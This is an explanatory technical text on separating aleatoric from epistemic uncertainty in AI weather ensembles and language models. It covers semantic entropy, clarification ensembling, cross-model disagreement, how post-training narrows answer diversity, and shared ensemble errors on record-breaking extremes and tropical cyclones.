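In *Bridging the Gap Between Bayesian Deep Learning and Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a model closely related to Pangu-Bayes. It replaces dropout with an explicit distribution for each weight. They first trained a deterministic network based on Pangu-Weather, then gave every weight a mean and a standard deviation and continued training. To make a forecast, they draw six sets of weights and combine each with eight perturbed inputs, for 48 members.

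To perturb the input, Xiong and colleagues multiply the change in the weather over the last six hours by a random factor that varies smoothly over the globe. If the temperature rose by 2 °C at a place where the factor is 1.05, the perturbed input has a rise of 2.1 °C. The perturbations are therefore large near fronts and storms, where forecasts are often uncertain, and almost zero where the weather is calm, even over an ocean with few observations. Unlike Aardvark's encoder noise, they do not depend on the observations, although Xiong and colleagues also call them aleatoric.

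The table shows the spread–skill ratios for two variables when the researchers varied only the weights, only the input, or both.

| Source of spread | 500 hPa geopotential, day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Temperature near the ground, day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Input only | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

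Using both sources of uncertainty clearly improved calibration in most cases. Xiong and colleagues conclude that input uncertainty matters most at short range and model uncertainty at long range. This holds for geopotential and wind, but for temperature, model uncertainty contributed more from the first day. A dropout ensemble they ran for comparison was substantially overconfident.

Multiplying each ratio by its forecast error gives the spread, and squaring the spread gives the variance. For geopotential, the two single-source variances add up to about 14% more than the variance of the combined ensemble at day 1 and about 65% more at day 10, so the single-source rows cannot be treated as shares of the total. At long lead times, either source alone can push the members almost as far apart as the weather naturally varies, so the other adds little spread.

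Xiong and colleagues also derive a formula that splits the variance of the combined ensemble, but in the opposite order to Almeida and colleagues. It measures the effect of the weights at the unperturbed input and averages the effect of the input over all the weights. For y = a + w + aw, where a is now the input perturbation and w the weights, the formula assigns a variance of 2 to the input and 1 to the weights. The same forecasts would therefore look mainly aleatoric by one paper's method and mainly epistemic by the other's.

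The amount of model uncertainty also depends on choices made before training. The loss is the average absolute error plus a penalty for departing from a preset distribution of weights. The error term alone would push the weights' standard deviations towards zero, because random changes to good weights usually make a forecast worse. The penalty prevents this. Xiong and colleagues set both its strength and the width of the preset distribution by hand, and they say the width controls how strongly the model is perturbed. Because the penalty's strength is fixed and the error is an average, duplicating the dataset would leave the best standard deviations unchanged, as Osband and colleagues found for dropout. In a full Bayesian calculation, the penalty would have less influence as the number of examples grew, and the weight distributions would narrow.

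## Language models: asking the same question many times

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and the sampling seed determines which one comes next. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce ten different answers from the same weights, much as GenCast produces different forecasts from one analysis.

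A clear factual question has only one right answer. As in the physical simulations that Shu and Barati Farimani tested, any differences in meaning between a model's answers come from missing knowledge, even though its weights stay fixed. An open question has many good answers, so the same amount of variation may be harmless.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to find wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant in some runs and a similar but wrong one in others.

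Counting different answers is not enough, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing. Their method therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model checks the implications.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

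If p_c is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

When a model does not reveal its token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace p_c, with similar results.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named Canberra, and ln 10, about 2.30, if each named a different city. If answers were not grouped by meaning, ten differently worded answers naming Canberra would also score 2.30.

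The grouping can fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

The 2024 tests covered five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now old. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each score predicted wrong answers. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

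Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0 even if that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### When several answers are right

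Suppose we instead ask the model to name an animal that lives in the desert, and its ten answers are six camels, three scorpions and one fennec fox. The semantic entropy is again 0.90, but every answer is right. As with the coins, we cannot tell from a single predicted distribution whether its spread comes from ignorance.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why semantic entropy works in one case and not the other. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's distribution. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

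CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The divergence KL(p* ‖ p) is the epistemic part, and it is zero only if the model's distribution is correct. If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(right answer) (−ln 0.6, or about 0.51, in the Canberra example). High entropy in the model's distribution then guarantees a substantial error, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy makes a small error likely, provided the model is accurate on average.

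When a question has several right answers, neither guarantee holds. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution over K possible answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero under one possible true distribution and at least ln K under another.

To test this, they estimated true answer distributions from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates are 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. The table shows the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by the model's epistemic error, where 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA questions have one answer, MAQA* questions have several, and many AmbigQA* questions have little or no ambiguity.

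| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Iterative prompting (feeding an earlier answer back) | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

The gap between TriviaQA and MAQA* was wider for larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the right answers, so the spread in their answers still reflects missing knowledge.

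These results depend on a strict definition of error. A model that always answered "heat" to the fire-triangle question would never be wrong, but its epistemic error would be about 1.9, because the experimenters assign a probability of only 0.01 to each answer the model never gave. A model that spread its answers evenly over the three components would score almost zero. This definition makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a distribution, as in weather forecasting, but a person who asked for one component would be satisfied with either model.

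Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, ran a more practical test that accepts any valid answer. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any one of several right answers (such as either main faction in the English Civil War), and one lacks information needed to answer it. They compared many uncertainty scores on three models similar in size to those in the previous test.

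Every score tracked correctness best on the single-answer questions. When several answers were valid, scores based on token probabilities sometimes did better than those based on agreement between samples. But when the researchers mixed all three kinds of question, agreement between samples often predicted correctness best, so sampling still has some practical value even when ambiguity makes it less reliable.

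Missing information can also produce too little variation. The models rarely responded with a clarifying question and usually answered under one interpretation. If a model uses the same interpretation every time, its answers agree and don't show the ambiguity.

Knowing in advance which questions are ambiguous would help predict errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained error predictors that treat ambiguous and unambiguous questions differently. This improved individual uncertainty scores by more than 10 points on standard datasets, on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 100 means rejecting them in the ideal order. Detecting ambiguity is harder. On one dataset, semantic entropy identified ambiguous questions with an AUC of only 0.54, while a classifier using the model's internal activations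 reached 0.73. Even in TriviaQA, about 16% of questions are ambiguous.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate ambiguity in the question from the model's lack of knowledge by varying the question and keeping the model fixed. A language model writes several clarifications of the input. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France. The model under test then answers each clarified question several times.

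If Y is the answer, X the question and C the clarification, the entropy of all the answers together splits into

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

The mutual information I(Y; C | X) measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues treat it as aleatoric. The remaining term is the average entropy after clarification. This split has the same form as the entropy split for an ensemble of networks, except that the variation between ensemble members is aleatoric here instead of epistemic.

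Suppose the two clarifications are equally likely. If the model names the right president for each country every time, the mutual information is ln 2, about 0.69, and the remainder is 0. If it names the same two people with equal probability whichever country the question specifies, the mutual information is 0 and the remainder is 0.69. The pooled answers alone would look the same in both cases, with an even split between two names.

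The main test used GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA and estimated each distribution from ten sampled answers. A second dataset, AmbigInst, contained deliberately ambiguous instructions. The table shows the AUC for identifying ambiguous inputs.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Different examples in the prompt, aleatoric part | 0.54 | Not tested |
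| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The method works well if the clarifications are good, so the main difficulty is writing them. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages. The method in the second row varied the examples in the prompt to imitate an ensemble of different networks, and it barely beat chance.

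Rewording a question can also help predict mistakes. When Hou and colleagues combined answers to several rewordings, the total entropy predicted errors on factual questions with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics problems the gain was small, from 0.88 to 0.90.

The method overestimates epistemic uncertainty for open questions. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" needs no clarification, so the variety of good answers stays in the remainder, which the method treats as epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty.

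Their use of "aleatoric" also differs from some of the earlier definitions. They call ambiguity irreducible because training would not remove it, but the user could remove it by naming the country. It would therefore be epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test. Tomov and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for ambiguity that no clarification can resolve.

### Feeding an earlier answer back

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed another approach, iterative prompting, which adds an earlier answer to the prompt and repeats the question. The idea is that a model with solid knowledge should not change its answer because the prompt contains a wrong one. The score compares the joint distribution of successive answers with the distribution they would have if they were independent.

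Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability. If A and B remain equally likely whichever answer the prompt contains, the answers are independent and the score is 0. If the model always repeats the answer in the prompt, only the pairs AA and BB occur, each with probability 0.5, and the score is ln 2, about 0.69. The method treats the independent variation as aleatoric and the dependence as epistemic.

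Unlike the pair prediction of Johnson and colleagues, iterative prompting involves no training on real pairs, so it has to assume that an ordinary language model already responds to earlier answers in the right way. This is a strong assumption, since a model may copy an answer just because it appears in the prompt, or may avoid repeating it. If a model that has seen "camel" always switches to "scorpion", and vice versa, only the two mixed pairs occur and the score is again 0.69, even though the model has learned both answers.

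The evidence for iterative prompting is mixed. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), the original paper reported gains mainly on questions with several valid answers and little benefit on standard single-answer ones. But in the tests by Tomov and colleagues, it did no better than semantic entropy on questions with several answers, except for a small gain with one or two models. Their strict definition of error may partly explain the difference.

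### Asking a different model

None of these methods reliably catches a wrong answer that one model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as model size increases, and that four representative types of error detector all have clear trouble with them. Adding a detector that uses a second model improved detection.

Hamidieh and colleagues measure a model's aleatoric uncertainty by how much its own answers differ in meaning, and its total uncertainty by how much they differ from the answers of a group of models. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. If one model always says Sydney and the others always say Canberra, that model's aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its total uncertainty is close to the maximum.

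The subtraction does not always give a sensible epistemic value. Suppose two answers score 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. A model outputs Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, while all the comparison models output Canberra. Two of the model's own answers differ with probability 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, but one of its answers differs from another model's with probability 0.40. The epistemic part is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, although the model is wrong 40% of the time. The total is easier to interpret because it measures how often other models' answers would differ from this model's.

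The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. For a fair comparison, both scores used ten answers, two from each of the five models for the total score and all ten from one model for the aleatoric score. Averaged over the models, the total score predicted errors better than the aleatoric score on all ten tasks. Its AUC was 0.15 higher on questions that require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 higher on questions within a conversation and 0.13 higher on translation from German. On short factual questions, using the total score raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than chance. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

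Comparing answers between models caught errors that resampling missed. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. Earlier methods skipped these cases because they compared models only when a model's own answers varied.

Disagreement between models brought limited gains on tasks with many valid answers or many ways to express them, and the epistemic part alone was often a worse guide than the variation within one model. Tomov and colleagues found the same pattern with their three models, whose disagreement was the most consistent score on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA*. Comparing models therefore helps with confident mistakes but does not resolve ambiguity. It also cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share.

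### How post-training narrows the spread

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large body of text, which rewards it for matching the distribution of possible continuations. They then post-train it on example answers and human preferences, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning can remove variation between samples without adding any knowledge.

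Suppose a model cannot distinguish between questions whose right answer is A and similar ones whose right answer is B, and A is right 60% of the time. Imitation teaches it to answer A with probability 0.6, which gives an entropy of about 0.67. Now reward it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is always to answer A. The share of right answers rises from 52% to 60%, but the entropy falls to 0, and the model still can't distinguish the two kinds of question. On the questions where B is right, it now gives the same wrong answer with every sampling seed.

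If both answers are always acceptable, the expected reward is 1 for every q, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward naturally leads to a loss of variety, even when several answers are valid. Developers often limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original.

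Measurements confirm that post-training narrows the range of meanings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model with two post-trained versions, one trained to reason at length and one to follow instructions. The measured difference in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12 and 0.11, and the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety in wording stayed the same or increased, so the answers may look more different than they are. On school mathematics problems, 16 samples had hardly more variety in meaning than one.

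In the reasoning model, earlier training stages reduced variety in meaning, and the reinforcement learning stage then increased it on most tasks, especially coding and summarization. How much the answers vary in meaning depends on the order and content of the training stages as well as on the reward.

Narrower answers are not a problem if the model has become more certain only where it is right. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives some support for that pattern, because most of the fall in entropy came from greater confidence on examples with high rewards. But *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also reduced the variety of answers to questions the model had not solved.

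A fall in entropy does less harm if it affects all questions about equally, because the uncertain questions still have the highest scores. It does more harm when entropy reaches zero on many questions, because the score can no longer rank them. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-trained models had zero entropy on most questions, even those with several right answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked errors less well after this training for Gemma (0.76, down from 0.91) and Qwen (0.73, down from 0.87), but slightly better for Llama (0.84, up from 0.80). Disagreement among the three models ranked errors about as well after the training (0.87) as before it (0.85).

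## Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

Networks that differ only in their training seeds have the same architecture, training data and loss, so they can all make the same mistake. Varying the sampling seeds and starting states as well may not reveal it. Comparing language models from different developers can expose a mistake that one model repeats, but most weather ensembles include no comparison with an outside model.

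### What retraining cannot measure

Let f be the true average outcome for some input, f̂ the average that one trained network predicts, and f̄ the mean of f̂ over all possible training runs. The error of a forecast then has three parts:

y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

The first part is noise in the outcome, the second is the same in every training run, and the third varies from run to run. The first and third average to zero and are unrelated, so the cross terms vanish after squaring and averaging:

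expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance across training runs

Squared bias and variance both come from the model, but the disagreement among retrained networks measures only the variance. Suppose all the networks are about 2 °C too cold, they typically differ from their mean by 0.1 °C, and the noise has a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then 1 + 4 + 0.01 = 5.01. The networks' disagreement accounts for only the 0.01, about a four-hundredth of the model error. Training a hundred more networks would make the variance estimate more precise but leave the ensemble mean about 2 °C too cold.

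As with FGN's four networks, the disagreement also leaves out errors that come from the choice of archive.

### How bias turns into apparent noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. They consider networks that output a mean f̂ and a variance σ̂², and that minimise

(y − f̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ ln σ̂²

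For any given f̂, this loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. If the true noise variance is σ², the network therefore learns

σ̂² = σ² + (f − f̂)²

In the example, each network would learn a noise variance of about 5 instead of 1. The total spread would then match the error, giving a spread–skill ratio close to 1, but the split would attribute almost all of the variance to noise, which causes only a fifth of the squared error. A ratio close to 1 therefore does not prove that the split is right. A forecaster who believed the split would see no point in improving the model, although removing the bias would cut the squared error by four-fifths.

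Training corrects a bias in a network's mean when the correction is easy to learn. The bias persists where the true pattern is too complicated for the network to learn from its data, often because of regularization, the restrictions developers impose to prevent overfitting.

The three researchers demonstrated this on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and slowly on the right, with noise that is almost zero on the left and grows towards the right. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the rapid oscillations. Its estimates on the left should have shown mainly epistemic uncertainty, but they showed substantial noise and little disagreement between networks. With more training points the networks agreed more closely, but their noise estimates still included error caused by their bias.

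To measure the full variance across training runs, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The table compares this reference variance with three common methods. It also lists the square of the paper's average bias, which has the same units as a variance and is the smallest value the average squared bias could have.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Squared average bias, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Squared average bias, 500 points |
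|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

With 100 points, the deep ensemble's average estimate of epistemic variance was about a sixth of the reference variance and a third of the ensemble's squared bias. Jiménez and colleagues write that every method's epistemic estimate fell below the reference, but the Laplace approximation's average estimate was a hundred times too high. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying curve.

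Deep ensembles did better in a test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The researchers divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance across all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the training seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave a variance of 0.0083, about two-thirds of the total. Retraining therefore captured most of the variance, but it could not measure the bias.

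### Are the two estimates distinct in practice?

If an aleatoric estimate absorbs model error, it may rise and fall with the epistemic estimate. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

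Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They obtained a correlation of 0.15 by taking the aleatoric estimate from an ordinary classifier and the epistemic estimate from a measure of distance from the training images. However, the distance method had been trained on the same kind and strength of image corruption used in the test, and it lost its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images when the corruption was stronger.

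The way classifiers convert scores to probabilities may account for part of the rest. The conversion curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If two networks give scores of 0.5 and −0.5, their probabilities are 62% and 38%. If they give scores of 5.5 and 4.5, their probabilities are 99.6% and 98.9%. The same difference in scores therefore produces a much larger difference in probabilities where the answer is uncertain anyway.

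*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) summarises a reply in which de Jong and colleagues argue that high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is not a sign of failure. They prove that valid estimates must be correlated when noisy cases are also hard to learn. They propose testing for orthogonality instead, which roughly means checking that each estimate responds to its own source of uncertainty and not to the other. Almeida and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they withheld a satellite instrument's data from Aardvark.

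The reply is right that correlation alone cannot settle the question, since the correct value is not zero. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) measured the correlation between true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties on 13 datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.42, close to the earlier limit of 0.45. The methods' excess correlation was less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, but estimates with a low excess were not necessarily accurate. The true values also depend on the benchmark's assumptions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* argues more generally that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth in the data, because it depends on the learner.

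*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result, with rank correlations of up to 0.91 between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The correlations fell when the researchers removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty, which they interpret as evidence that the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds. That interpretation seems too generous, because removing cases where both estimates are high lowers the correlation even if the models have not learned the distinction.

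### Storms missing from the training data

A network's noise estimate can include its bias only for errors it makes during training. For an event unlike anything in the training archive, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can both be too small.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, a deterministic network, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every training map with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone in ERA5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they made an equally small archive that kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version of the archive and ran each network from 51 starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

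Hurricane Lee of 2023 fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones also fell below it, about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without them first weakened the storm and then kept it above 980 hPa for all five days. Varying these networks' training seed and starting state therefore produced no forecast of a Category 5 storm. Across 20 such storms, none of their forecasts reached the lowest observed pressure, and the few that fell to 970 hPa did so because the calculation became unstable.

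Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem either. In the study's *Supporting Information*, the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and weak cyclones.

The test has two limits as evidence about ensembles. Sun and colleagues reduced the starting perturbations to a tenth of their size in ECMWF's data assimilation ensemble, which made the spread too small. FourCastNet also has no sampling seed, and the researchers did not test any generative models. They expect generative models to have the same difficulty because these models learn in essentially the same way, by predicting the next weather state without built-in physics.

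Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data hurt the forecasts much less. The networks still predicted that storms there would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. The networks had evidently learned something from similar storms elsewhere, so they may be able to forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have occurred in another.

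### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three deterministic networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a value as a record if it passed the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. For average weather, the networks mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, but HRES was better on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times. The networks' underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme training value.

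*Beyond the record* (2026) objects that even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low on events selected for being extremely high. Suppose the correct forecast distribution is Gaussian with a mean of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 33 °C. Outcomes above 33 °C average 33.9 °C, so the perfect mean forecast looks 3.9 °C too cold. For outcomes above 35 °C, it looks 5.6 °C too cold. As the threshold rises, the apparent error grows almost as fast, without limit.

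This selection effect does not explain why HRES did better. A single physics run varies more than an average does, but its variations help only if they match those of the real weather, which requires extra information. HRES may get that information from its finer grid, or the networks may have a real bias. Zhang and colleagues also tested events that both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted to be records, and HRES was still more accurate.

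The results for generative models are more favourable. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The table covers only records, and its second column gives the number of records observed for each one predicted, so 1 is ideal.

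| Ensemble | Observed records per predicted record, day 3 | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The spread of the generative ensembles therefore gave some warning of most heat records. A temperature that sets a May record in one place may be normal there in July, or normal in May a few hundred kilometres away, so a network can learn about it from other maps. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because the networks trained without strong cyclones had no comparable tropical storm to learn from.

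How well the models score depends on the reference data. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results, in which the generative models did better than the physics-based ensemble. Against ERA5, they lost this advantage at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, they were again better, but 50–52% of station records were above every member. Some of these misses occur because a station can be hotter than the average of its grid cell. Others may come from errors in the analyses used to train the networks. Scoring against an analysis cannot detect these errors.

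Tropical cyclones show a clearer shared error. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three generative models, GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* FGN predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds early in the forecast. Their ensembles had too little spread around cyclones, and the analysed wind was too often above every member, even though FGN's ensemble combines models trained from four different seeds.

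Both models may underestimate cyclone winds because ERA5 does. They were trained on ERA5 before being fine-tuned on operational analyses, and their winds stayed closer to ERA5's than to those in the analyses. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove ERA5 is the cause.

Such an error would barely change a global spread–skill ratio, because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. Suppose an ensemble has the correct variance of 1 everywhere but a bias of 2 at the cyclone points. The average squared error is 1 + 0.005 × 4 = 1.02, so the ratio is 1/√1.02 ≈ 0.99 globally but 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 within the cyclones.

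### Looking for a shared error

Adding a network with a different architecture helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two networks' forecasts differ by 3 °C if one is 2 °C too cold and the other is 1 °C too warm, but they agree if both are 2 °C too cold. Measured against ERA5, FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average bias in peak winds than GenCast for about the first six days, so a model's design does affect its bias. But comparing the two models could not reveal that ERA5's winds are too weak.

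Zhang and colleagues found that their three networks tended to predict records for the same times and places. They inferred that the networks err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. That is plausible, but this agreement is weak evidence for it, since accurate forecasts would also agree.

Training on different data could correct errors that models share even when their architectures differ. The experiment with single ocean basins suggests that even storms from another region help. Sun and colleagues propose adding extreme events from physics-based simulations to the training data, as do Zhang and colleagues. The networks would then also learn any errors in those simulations.

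Physics-based forecasts are a useful comparison because their equations can apply to storms that are not in the archive. If they show a much stronger storm than every member of a learned ensemble, forecasters have good reason to distrust the ensemble's narrow spread. Agreement between the two is less reassuring, because ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and the networks can inherit that model's errors. The physics-based ensemble also missed far more heat records than GenCast or FGN.

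The most direct check is to compare forecasts with observations. Squared errors alone cannot separate bias from noise, but signed errors can if the bias keeps the same direction. In the 2 °C example, the average error over 100 independent forecasts would have a standard error of about 0.1 °C, so the bias would be obvious. The forecaster has to group cases by what was known beforehand, such as the season or the predicted temperature, because grouping them by outcome would bring back the selection effect.

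Such a correction can still fail for extremes. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble using errors from 2018 and 2019. The corrected forecasts had the best spread–skill ratio of the four, but predicted far too many records, probably because their Gaussian shape did not fit the most extreme temperatures.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds is sensible for deep ensembles, but the Laplace results show that it isn't safe for every method. For an event with no precedent, there are no past errors to check. Developers can imitate this by removing known extremes from the archive and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did. Each of their networks took about 28 GPU-days to train, far less than an FGN network, so the test would take much more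 compute for a leading model. It also covers only the kinds of event that developers think to remove.
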